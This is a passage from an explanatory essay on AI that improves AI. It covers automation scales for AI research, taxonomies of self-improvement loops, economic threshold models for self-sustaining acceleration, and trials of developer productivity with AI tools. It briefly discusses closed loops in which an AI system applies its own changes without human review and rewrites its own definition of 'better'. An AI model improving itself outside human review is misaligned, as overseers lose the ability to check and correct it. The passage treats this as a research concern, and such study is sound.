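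Salvaggio has a point even before we consider the signals, because Claude does not improve itself. One model writes code that helps train another model with different weights, and the first model stays the same.

One possible reply is that the self is larger than the model. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a person's mind can extend beyond her head. They imagine two people, Inga and Otto, who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls the address and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook, so he looks up the address there and goes. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for her, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he also believed it before he looked it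 up, and that his belief was in the notebook. In general, they argue, a process that would count as part of a person's thinking inside her head should also count outside it.

Clark and Chalmers don't extend the mind to everything a person uses. They count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can easily look things up in it, and trusts it automatically. He also consciously endorsed its contents in the past, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this condition was necessary.

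An engineer and her coding agent meet some of these conditions. The agent is nearly always available and answers quickly. But she has never seen most of the information it uses, and if she has to check its code line by line, she does not trust it automatically. As agents become more reliable, she may start to trust hers automatically, which would bring the two closer to being one mind by Clark and Chalmers's standard. But by then she may contribute very little. Otto, who trusts his notebook completely, still decides which museum to visit, but an engineer whose agent picks the research projects no longer makes that kind of decision.

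The argument itself is also controversial. One objection is that something can constantly affect how a person thinks without being part of her mind, as coffee does. But whether there is a stage of development does not depend on where minds end. It is enough to say which unit does the redesigning and keep to that unit throughout.

Whether the transitional stage has begun depends on what we count as redesigning itself. A single model redesigns almost nothing of itself, so by that measure the stage has not begun. Humanity together with its tools has been redesigning its software since the beginning of culture, and it now also designs the chips on which some of its thinking runs, so on a generous reading it is already turning into Life 3.0. But that reading also makes iron and railways part of the transition, which makes it hard to say what is new about AI.

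An AI company, including its staff, models and computers, is a more useful unit. It redesigns its own models, which do a growing share of that work, and it buys its chips from other firms. *Recursive Criticality* similarly models an AI R&D system instead of an isolated agent. Within the company, an improvement in the model speeds up research. One can also watch work pass from people to AI there, whereas if humanity and its tools are treated as one self, the work only moves between parts of that self.

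This answers the question about the self, but Salvaggio's worry about signals remains. In today's AI companies, people still make many of the judgements about what counts as better.

### A crashing run from AL0 to AL5

Several scales divide the path from human research to AI that improves itself. Epoch AI's scale for AI R&D tasks runs from AL0 to AL5, where AL stands for automation level. One group of these tasks is monitoring runs, which includes catching problems as they emerge and getting the runs back on course.

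Suppose that a training run on several thousand chips crashes about every six hours. Nobody knows why yet, but the program that feeds text to the chips never frees some of its memory. Sooner or later one machine runs out, and the whole run stops. Each time, the engineer on duty restarts it from the last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights. The levels would look something like this:

- AL0: She does not use AI. She reads the logs, suspects a faulty chip and replaces a machine, but the run crashes again. On the third day she plots the memory use, sees it climb before each crash, and finds and fixes the leak.
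- AL1: AI is an occasional convenience. She asks a chatbot what an unfamiliar error message means, which saves her ten minutes, and does everything else as before.
- AL2: AI speeds up parts of the task. It compares the logs of the last ten crashes and finds that memory use rose before all of them. She concludes that there is a leak, tracks it down and writes the fix with some help, reviewing every line.
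- AL3: AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. She tells an agent to look for leaks in the program. It finds two suspects, writes a patch for each and tests both on a few spare machines. She chooses between them, decides whether it is safe to change the program in the middle of a run, and restarts it.
- AL4: AI does most of the task from a general request. She asks the agent to find out why the run keeps crashing and to fix it. It finds the leak, tests a patch and proposes a restart. She notices that this restart would skip some of the training data, has the agent correct the plan, and approves it.
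- AL5: AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. An agent that watches the run detects the first crash at three in the morning, repairs the program and restarts the run. She reads about it over breakfast, or doesn't.

The engineer's working time shrinks at nearly every level, but her role changes most between AL3 and AL4, where she moves from directing the work to supervising it.

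Even at AL5, the agent only keeps the run going. People chose the architecture and data, and decided the run was worth its cost. Sometimes a troubled run should be abandoned, but that is a separate decision, and AI might be at AL1 for it. A company can therefore have many tasks at AL5 without coming close to strong recursion.

*ZGCM-1* gives an example of this unevenness. Its team rated its own work by consensus on a similar scale. The team placed experimentation and monitoring at level 4, along with deployment engineering. It placed seven other tasks at level 3, and the design of model architectures and of learning algorithms at level 2. The team concluded that describing autonomy task by task made more sense than giving the whole workflow one level.

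On Epoch AI's scale, the stage could reasonably begin when the typical AI R&D task reaches AL3, since AI then does large parts of the work. It would end when choosing goals and judging results reach AL5. The two scales don't match exactly, but by this standard the ZGCM-1 team is probably inside the stage, and nowhere near its end.

These markers depend on ratings that Epoch AI calls quite subjective. Epoch AI also notes that future AI systems might make progress in ways very unlike human research, which a list of human tasks would miss. An intelligence explosion could also begin well before AI automates everything, while an engineer is still approving restarts, because AI that only assists researchers already speeds them up.

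### Five levels and two axes

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint from September 2026, defines five levels of how much an AI system decides about its own improvement. Researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions wrote it. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI at the lowest level carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. At the next level, it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. At later levels, it works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after its release. At the fifth, it persistently refines the methods used to improve AI.

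On this scale, an improvement has to outlast the task, and successors have to inherit it. A chatbot that corrects one of its answers does not qualify, nor does an agent that repairs a single training run. The agent might qualify if it also adds a memory check to the code that trains every later model. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the preprint had not been peer reviewed. The researchers gave no timetable, but they thought the path was clearer in software engineering than in robotics or scientific discovery.

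A system can rank high on Epoch AI's scale and low on this one. A spam filter that retrains itself every night, with nobody watching, would be at AL5 on the first scale for that task but at the lowest of the five levels on the second. This is because it only follows a procedure that engineers gave it.

Claiming a level is easier than showing that a system has reached it. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which is about reusable skills for robots and other embodied agents, is fairly careful here. It places its own system at the first three of the five levels and does not claim the fifth. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) grades the evidence directly, on a scale from L0 to L3. L1 requires a gain that lasts into later attempts. L2 also requires the system to have changed part of its own improvement process, and that change must govern later updates. L3 requires the changed process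 to produce larger gains from the same starting point with matched resources, which amounts to passing a swap test. The paper records the amount of human involvement separately, so a system does not get a higher grade for running without people.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) use two axes instead of a ladder. They collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and sorted most of them by what the system improves, with a separate group for theory.

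| What the system improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in use | Revising an answer, or rewriting the instructions and tools around the model | 393 |
| Its training | Learning from data or rewards that it generated itself | 340 |
| Its evaluator | Building a better judge of answers | 318 |
| The research process | Proposing hypotheses and running experiments | 139 |
| None of these (theory, limits and safety) | Working out where self-improvement must stop | 60 |

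The other axis is how closed the loop is, which depends on who checks the improvements. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal, such as a set of tests, shows whether a change is an improvement, and people audit the outcomes and control the release. In a closed loop, the system makes, checks and applies its changes without human review. In the crashing-run example, a human is in the loop at AL4 because the engineer approves the repair. At AL5, a human is on the loop if she audits the agent's repairs every week, and the loop is closed if nobody audits them.

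Nearly all the papers describe systems with a human on the loop. Closed loops are rare in every category, and Chen, Wang and Qu worry most about a closed loop in which the system rewrites its own definition of "better". The counts show roughly where researchers are working, but are weak evidence of what AI has achieved. About 74% of the papers appeared in 2026, one person checked the classification, which was based largely on keywords, and AI companies publish only some of their work.

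Salvaggio took his point about signals partly from this survey, which treats every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can replace human judgement. Chen, Wang and Qu find that self-improvement works best where the signal is most reliable. They rank formal proof checkers highest and a model's unaided evaluation of its own work lowest. They also divide the choice of research directions, which still involves people, into two problems. Better signals help with the first, verification, but their ranking of signals does not cover the second, deciding what is worth evaluating. People might therefore stop judging results long before they stop choosing goals, and the stage could take a long time to end.

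The two axes also leave out how a single system develops. A system that improved its answers, then its evaluator, and then its research methods would appear in three places, like three unrelated systems. Yet such a sequence would show a distinct dynamic if each improvement helped with the next. Chen, Wang and Qu considered adding development as a third axis but decided against it because they knew of no measurement in the 1,250 papers that could be used for it.

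## Economic models of AI that improves AI

Yudkowsky had no measurements from which to estimate his k, the amount of further improvement each improvement leads to. Economists have since restated his question in terms that data could answer, at least in principle. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds a model of AI research step by step, then estimates its parts from publicly available data.

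Economic models of AI that improves AI are used to study when progress would become self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if all outside inputs, such as the number of researchers and the supply of chips, stopped growing. Automating all AI research would not guarantee this, because progress could still run into the diminishing returns that Chalmers and Thorstad described.

### A model of research with a loop in it

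The model consists of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input grows by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. If 1% more fertiliser gives a farmer 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat to fertiliser is 0.3. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so if 1% more wheat adds 0.5% to the farmer's income, 1% more fertiliser adds 0.15%.

Cunningham and colleagues start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In it, the pace of discovery depends on the number of researchers and on what they have already discovered. For AI, the stock of discoveries is algorithmic efficiency. This has grown a great deal: the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026. With A for algorithmic efficiency and L for research labour, the model is often written as:

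yearly gain in A = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ is the elasticity of the yearly gain with respect to labour. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent 1 − β is the elasticity of the yearly gain with respect to past discoveries. Past discoveries can help with new ones, but they also leave fewer easy ones to make, and β measures how much harder the work gets on balance.

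Suppose that efficiency doubles while the number of researchers stays the same. If the yearly gain also doubles, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If the yearly gain rises by only half, the percentage rate falls. The outcome therefore depends on whether the elasticity of the yearly gain to A is above or below 1:

- Below 1, growth slows as efficiency rises, and progress fizzles out unless someone keeps adding researchers or other inputs.
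- At exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate.
- Above 1, each gain raises the growth rate, so the acceleration sustains itself.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, this elasticity has been well below 1, which fits Thorstad's account of Moore's law.

The next step is to add AI to the research staff. A more efficient algorithm produces a more capable model from the same computing power, and that model helps find an even more efficient algorithm. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this loop as a workforce that enlarges itself.

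In the model, the loop adds a second path from past efficiency to new discoveries. Its strength is the elasticity of capability to efficiency, multiplied by the elasticity of discovery to capability. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the total exceeds 1:

direct effect of past discoveries + strength of the loop through AI > 1

For example, the direct effect might be 0.4. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 0.8%, the loop adds another 0.4. The total is 0.8, so progress still fades without new inputs. If the AI later becomes more useful, so that 1% more capability speeds up discovery by 1.4%, the loop adds 0.7 and the total rises to 1.1, which is enough for progress to sustain itself. People may still be doing much of the research at that point, because the condition depends only on how strongly each improvement helps with the next.

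### Fifteen per cent per point

To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. They then need three numbers: how much a given increase in effort raises efficiency, how much a given increase in efficiency raises capability, and how much a given increase in capability raises effort.

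*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies and the supply of chips have also roughly tripled each year. Each doubling of research effort has therefore come with about one doubling of efficiency, so the return to research is about 1.

For the second, they compare models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the computing power used to train them. If capability is defined as the exponential of the ECI score, its elasticity with respect to computing power is about 6.5, so doubling computing power adds about 4.5 points to the score. They assume that doubling efficiency adds as much.

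They have almost no evidence for the third number, so they calculate how large it would have to be to keep the loop going. Doubling research effort doubles efficiency, which adds 4.5 ECI points. Those 4.5 points must then double research effort again, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

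The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not conclusively found any uplift for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift in a company poll. That is a doubling every eight points, or about 9% per point, while the condition requires a doubling every 4.5 points. To meet the threshold over the same 16 points, the uplift would have had to be roughly ninefold if calculated by compounding 15% per point, or twelvefold if calculated as a doubling every 4.5 points.

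Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also covers only people's work. Research needs chips too, so total research effort rises by less. Both points imply that the present is further below the threshold.

But 9% is an average over more than a year of models, and the effect of each point has probably been rising. If there had been no uplift over the first eight points and a fourfold uplift over the last eight, the average would be the same, but the recent rate would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. Nobody has published uplift figures detailed enough to rule this out.

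The threshold itself also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates but use only one of them in their calculation. If research effort grows threefold a year in every case, the others give quite different answers:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
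| 2.5-fold | First round of training, at the largest scale | about 18% |
| 3-fold | First round of training | about 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All training methods | about 13% |
| 10-fold | All training methods | about 7% |

Under the last estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough to cross the threshold. The reported uplift is probably inflated, so this doesn't show that companies have crossed it, but the finding that they are below it is weaker than the single figure of 15% suggests. The threshold could also be higher than 15%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is producing less, which raises the threshold.

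Another way to estimate how much one ECI point adds to research is to treat a more capable model as equivalent to more copies of a weaker one. Older data imply that one point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more copies. Cunningham and colleagues multiply this figure by the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems, because extra AI labour adds to research only in proportion to that share. Even if a point were worth 30% more copies, the share would have to be about half for the point to add 15% to research. The researchers found no data on the share but think it is probably still low.

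They name three main unknowns: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside AI companies, how the companies divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI, and how much of the technical progress comes from the models. Some of this information would be easy to collect. For example, a company could ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

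### Why the loop might weaken

The loop's strength can change. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and AI does 90 hours of that work ten times faster. Those 90 hours shrink to nine and the other ten stay the same, so the project takes 19 hours, which is about 5.3 times faster overall. Computer engineers call this limit on the overall speedup Amdahl's law. The same arithmetic limited Licklider's gains from a purely clerical machine.

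The rule also shows that the elasticity falls as AI gets faster. If AI doubles its speed again, the project takes 14.5 hours, making it about 31% faster. But if AI is already 100 times faster than people at its 90 hours of work, doubling its speed makes the whole project only 4% faster, so that doubling does little to help produce the next improvement.

The remaining ten hours might consist of human judgement, such as deciding what to try or whether a result is real. How much this holds back research depends partly on whether people can reorganise the work around it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a large number of tasks, some of which only people can do. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions and people must do a tenth of them, research can become at most ten times more productive even with unlimited AI, as in Amdahl's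 law. But researchers can often make up for less of one task with more of another. They might run several mediocre experiments instead of one well-chosen one. With the moderate amount of substitution that Tadepalli assumes, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 370 times. The paper's range for the amount of substitution includes fixed proportions, so nobody can yet say whether a small remainder of human work would limit research seriously or only slightly.

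#### Computing power for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. If more thinking can replace some of the tests, AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips. If it can't, they will generate ideas faster than they can test them.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, using the past behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The measure is called the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, the two inputs can replace each other fairly well, and below 1, a shortage of either holds back the other. Between 2014 and 2024, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers. The more strongly a company responded by buying more computing power per employee, the more easily it could presumably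 replace one with the other.

The basic model estimates the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing at 2.58, so thinking can replace a lot of computing. The other model counts experiments instead of raw computing power, and assumes that a useful experiment has to grow with the size of the company's best models. Under that assumption, experiments became more expensive, because models grew faster than computing became cheaper. This model's estimate is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra thinking is worthless without extra experiments.

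Under the first result, a self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed number of chips is possible if the returns to research are high enough. Under the second, such an acceleration requires ideas to become so much easier to find over time that a constant number of human researchers could start it without AI, a condition Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Their data cannot show which model is right. They have only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. An error in the assumed ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade,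 the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

#### Gains that depend on scale

Much therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of that gain by training small models with and without particular innovations. Together, all the innovations they tested increased efficiency by a factor of only 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7.

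They then trained models of several sizes and found one change that became more valuable with scale, the move from LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time) to the Transformer (the architecture behind today's language models). They calculated that better balancing model size and the amount of training data also helps more at large scale. When they extended these trends to the training budgets of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Counted in doublings, 88% of it came from these two changes.

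If that pattern continues, a company with a fixed number of chips would lose much of the benefit of new algorithms. It might also miss the best ones, because an important method can look unremarkable in a small test. This favours Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic model. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's growing advantage using networks of at most 29 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. They knew what to look for, but their result suggests that a careful series of small experiments can reveal a good deal about large ones.

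*Algorithmic progress in language models* reached a different answer by fitting statistical models to published results. It found little sign that algorithms had changed how performance improves with scale. The experiments isolate causes better because they change one thing at a time, while the published models differ in many ways at once. But the experiments covered only small models, and the 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation from them, so it is less certain than the finding that scale matters.

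Even if past gains depended on scale, future ones might not. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because companies kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips had been fixed, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories do to some extent today. An AI system told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips might look for such methods too. This is a reasonable reply, but it shows only that such methods could exist.

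Scale also creates a problem for the calibration, which relies on a single rate of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of growing models that all use the same technique, which activates only part of the network at a time. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. A company could therefore report rapid progress against an old baseline without discovering anything new.

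### Spurts and narrow abilities

AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train, split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only the second. If AI makes the second process twice as efficient, the total falls to $75 million. Another doubling brings it to $62.5 million. The total can never fall below $50 million, however efficient the second process becomes. Progress might accelerate for a while but would then stall until AI could help with the first process too.

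Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because a method approaches a natural ceiling. If the low-level programs that run calculations on the chips already use 50% of the chips' capacity, improving them can at most double the speed. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. It would therefore be useful to know which parts of the training process AI is improving, because a company that reports a large speedup may have found a way to accelerate progress in general, or it may have used up the gains in one easily tested part of training.

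The loop also depends on only some of AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce goods and services in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones appear in the condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate in a self-sustaining way. AI could become extremely good at optimising training code, where a computer can check the result in minutes, and remain mediocre at work that has little data or no quick test.

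This means that acceleration could be uneven, with mathematics and software advancing very quickly while hospitals and building firms change little. Broad capabilities would accelerate too only if better algorithms kept improving them at roughly the present rate. Success in narrow tasks might eventually lead to this, for instance if an AI discovered a way for models to learn new tasks from very few examples. But faster progress in algorithms alone would not bring about Tegmark's third stage, which requires abilities well beyond writing better training code.

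### A reproduction number for research

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* derives a similar threshold using a reproduction number, which in epidemiology is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below. In the model, the reproduction number compares how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity with how much harder the next improvement has become.

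Only part of the possible benefit reaches the next generation of models. Suppose an improvement would make research 12% more productive if the company could use everything the AI produced. Staff can evaluate and integrate only half of it, so the actual gain is 6%. The next improvement has also become 8% harder to find, so the reproduction number is 6 divided by 8, or 0.75. If the company reviews the AI's work more efficiently and can use 80% of it, the gain is 9.6%. The reproduction number then rises to 1.2, above the threshold of 1, even though the AI is the same and people still review its work.

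This threshold is closely related to that of Cunningham and colleagues. Rearranged, their condition is that the strength of the loop through AI, divided by the rate at which discoveries become harder, must exceed 1. Their figure of 9% a point gives a little under 0.6. One improvement made with outside inputs would then lead to about 0.6 of a further improvement, which would lead to about a third of another, and so on. The whole series adds up to roughly 2.3 improvements. A loop well below the threshold can therefore more than double the effect of the researchers and chips a company adds, and a loop at 0.9 would multiply it tenfold. In both cases, progress would slow if the company stopped adding them.

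In the basic version of the model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress is poor evidence that a loop has crossed the threshold. The faster improvement that METR estimated for Anthropic's models is compatible with a loop that could not sustain itself. A loop just above the threshold can also be missed, because its improvements build on one another so slowly at first that the change looks like ordinary growth.

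The model adds two factors to the simple condition. The first is the delay before an improvement helps to build a successor, which limits how fast the loop can run. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of an improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however much work the company does in parallel. The second is that research becomes harder as an approach nears its limits, so the reproduction number can rise above 1 for a time and then fall below it again. A new architecture could raise it above 1 once more.

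In one of the paper's simulations, which has no feedback from AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level competence, arrives after 24 years, and superintelligence, a more advanced level, arrives after 96. With feedback that always stays below the threshold for becoming self-sustaining, AGI arrives about 2.7 years earlier and superintelligence about 22 years earlier. The dates have no value as forecasts, because the key parameters are invented and the 24 years were chosen to fit expert surveys. But the comparison shows how feedback below the threshold could still make a large difference over a long period.

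The model also makes it harder to treat a single AI company as the unit that redesigns itself. Three companies might each have a reproduction number of 0.6 for their own improvements, and also gain from one another through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs. If each company gains 0.25 from each of the other two, the three together have a reproduction number of 1.1. The industry could then sustain an acceleration that no company could sustain alone, and an audit of one company might miss it entirely.

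### The case for stronger loops

Some researchers expect the loop to be much stronger once AI can do all the work of a human researcher. Better algorithms could then increase the number of AI researchers as well as their capability. If an algorithm halves the computing power that a model needs to run, the same chips can run twice as many. When AI labour can completely replace human labour and experiments are not a bottleneck, the loop accelerates if each doubling of research effort brings more than one doubling of efficiency.

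In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson started from full automation. Tadepalli reports that they put the number of doublings between 1 and 4, a range almost entirely above the threshold. Other estimates he collects are lower or overlap this range, with central values of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. These figures come from periods when the number of researchers and the supply of chips were both growing. If some of the gains depended on the extra chips, as Gundlach and colleagues believe, the returns would be lower with a fixed number of chips.

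Tadepalli himself objects to treating AI researchers as interchangeable. The usual model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that require people limit progress. Improving capability alone forces the company to spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

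Tadepalli estimates that a doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient, barely above the required twofold. For capability he uses METR's time horizons, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do, which is easily fast enough. He then drew values for his uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws, a result he regards as more reliable than the 49%.

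The capability estimate looks generous because it assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Deciding which experiment to run may take a good researcher an hour, but AI could still be bad at it after learning to do week-long programming projects. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which Tadepalli acknowledges could be one of the biggest obstacles. On the other hand, it excludes AI that chooses research directions far better than any person, which could make the loop stronger.

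Tadepalli's result is compatible with that of Cunningham and colleagues, who find the loop too weak at present, because the loop could become strong enough later. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what an extra point of capability has added to research since early 2025, while people still did much of the work. Tadepalli asks where growth would eventually lead if the trends of recent years continued and AI took over more and more tasks.

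Financial feedback loops could make up some of the difference. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, and these produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues draw on 2026 work by Davidson and three co-authors that shows how to combine several such loops. No single loop has to exceed the threshold if they are strong enough together. If the loop through algorithms has a strength of a little under 0.6, the others would have to supply the remaining 0.4 or so. This would be a different kind of acceleration, however, because it depends on a growing supply of chips, and chip factories take much longer to build than software.

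### Progress below the threshold

These models describe the transitional stage more exactly than a list of tasks can. While the loop is below the threshold, AI multiplies the effect of the people and chips a company adds, but progress still depends on adding them. The multiplier is close to 1 in research without AI and grows as the loop gets stronger. Above the threshold, acceleration would be self-sustaining, and progress would speed up even without more people or chips.

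The model also gives a condition for leaving this regime, which may be met before or after people stop contributing goals and judgement. A company might meet it while its researchers still choose every project. Or AI might take over all the choices while the loop is still too weak to meet it, because experiments use too many chips or the good ideas are running out. Progress would then still depend on how fast people, or their machines, could build more chips.

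A company is unlikely to stop hiring and buying chips to test whether its progress keeps accelerating, but it could track how many ECI points it takes to double its research productivity. On the most favourable reading of Anthropic's poll, the average since early 2025 has been about eight points. Under Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions, the loop would sustain itself if that number fell below about 4.5.

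## Studies of people who work with AI tools

The most favourable estimate of how much AI speeds up AI development relies on Anthropic's poll of its own staff, but people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial that recorded working times, programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

### Two trials with open-source developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, that took about two hours each. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use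 AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. Before they started, they had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had shortened them by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, perhaps because they already knew which line to change and the AI had to find it first. Becker and colleagues say AI may still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

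The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is quite uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The models they used are also long out of date. But the gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is still a good reason to be careful with self-reports, because better models do not make it easier to estimate how long a task would have taken without them.

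In August 2025, METR, where Becker and colleagues work, began a second trial with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have been a reason. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. Others started an agent and worked on something else while it ran, which made it hard to tell how long either task took.

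METR believes that the missing tasks are the ones where AI helps most, so the true speedup is probably larger than the estimates. This is plausible, as one developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. But METR's argument relies on what developers expect from AI, and in the first trial they expected it to speed them up when it actually slowed them down. The refusals show only that many developers now strongly prefer working with AI, which makes it harder to find a comparison group that works without it.

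### Faster work and more valuable work

In May 2026, METR also published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, on how AI had changed their work (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast. When asked about value instead of speed, the median respondent said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question.

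AI can speed up a task a lot without helping the project much, because it also changes which tasks people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days. But she would not have built the dashboard without AI, and her project may hardly need it.

Value is a better measure than speed for models of AI improving AI, because these models estimate how much more progress a company makes. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's own surveys think about how much faster they do their current tasks, which would inflate their answers. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, nevertheless infers from the growth in Anthropic's merged code that its researchers' output has more than doubled, though others at METR disagree.

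On one wording of the value question, the median respondent put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. A rise seems plausible, but there are reasons to doubt its size. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

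### From code to released software

Records of developers' output avoid the problem of self-reports, though researchers still have to decide what to count. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which other developers normally review before someone merges it into the project.

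The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer, the measure used for the target, rose 2.31-fold.

Some of that increase came from other changes at the company, so he and his colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after she started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that output rose 1.46-fold. It rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, then kept rising as she used it more. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Two stricter methods, which compare her only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, give average gains of 14% and 18%, and the 18% gain is not statistically significant.

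People can also game a public target, for instance by splitting one change into three. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. In code repositories created before 2022, AI raised output by about 12%, which was not statistically significant, compared with 44% in newer ones. This fits the METR trial, where AI did badly on large, old projects.

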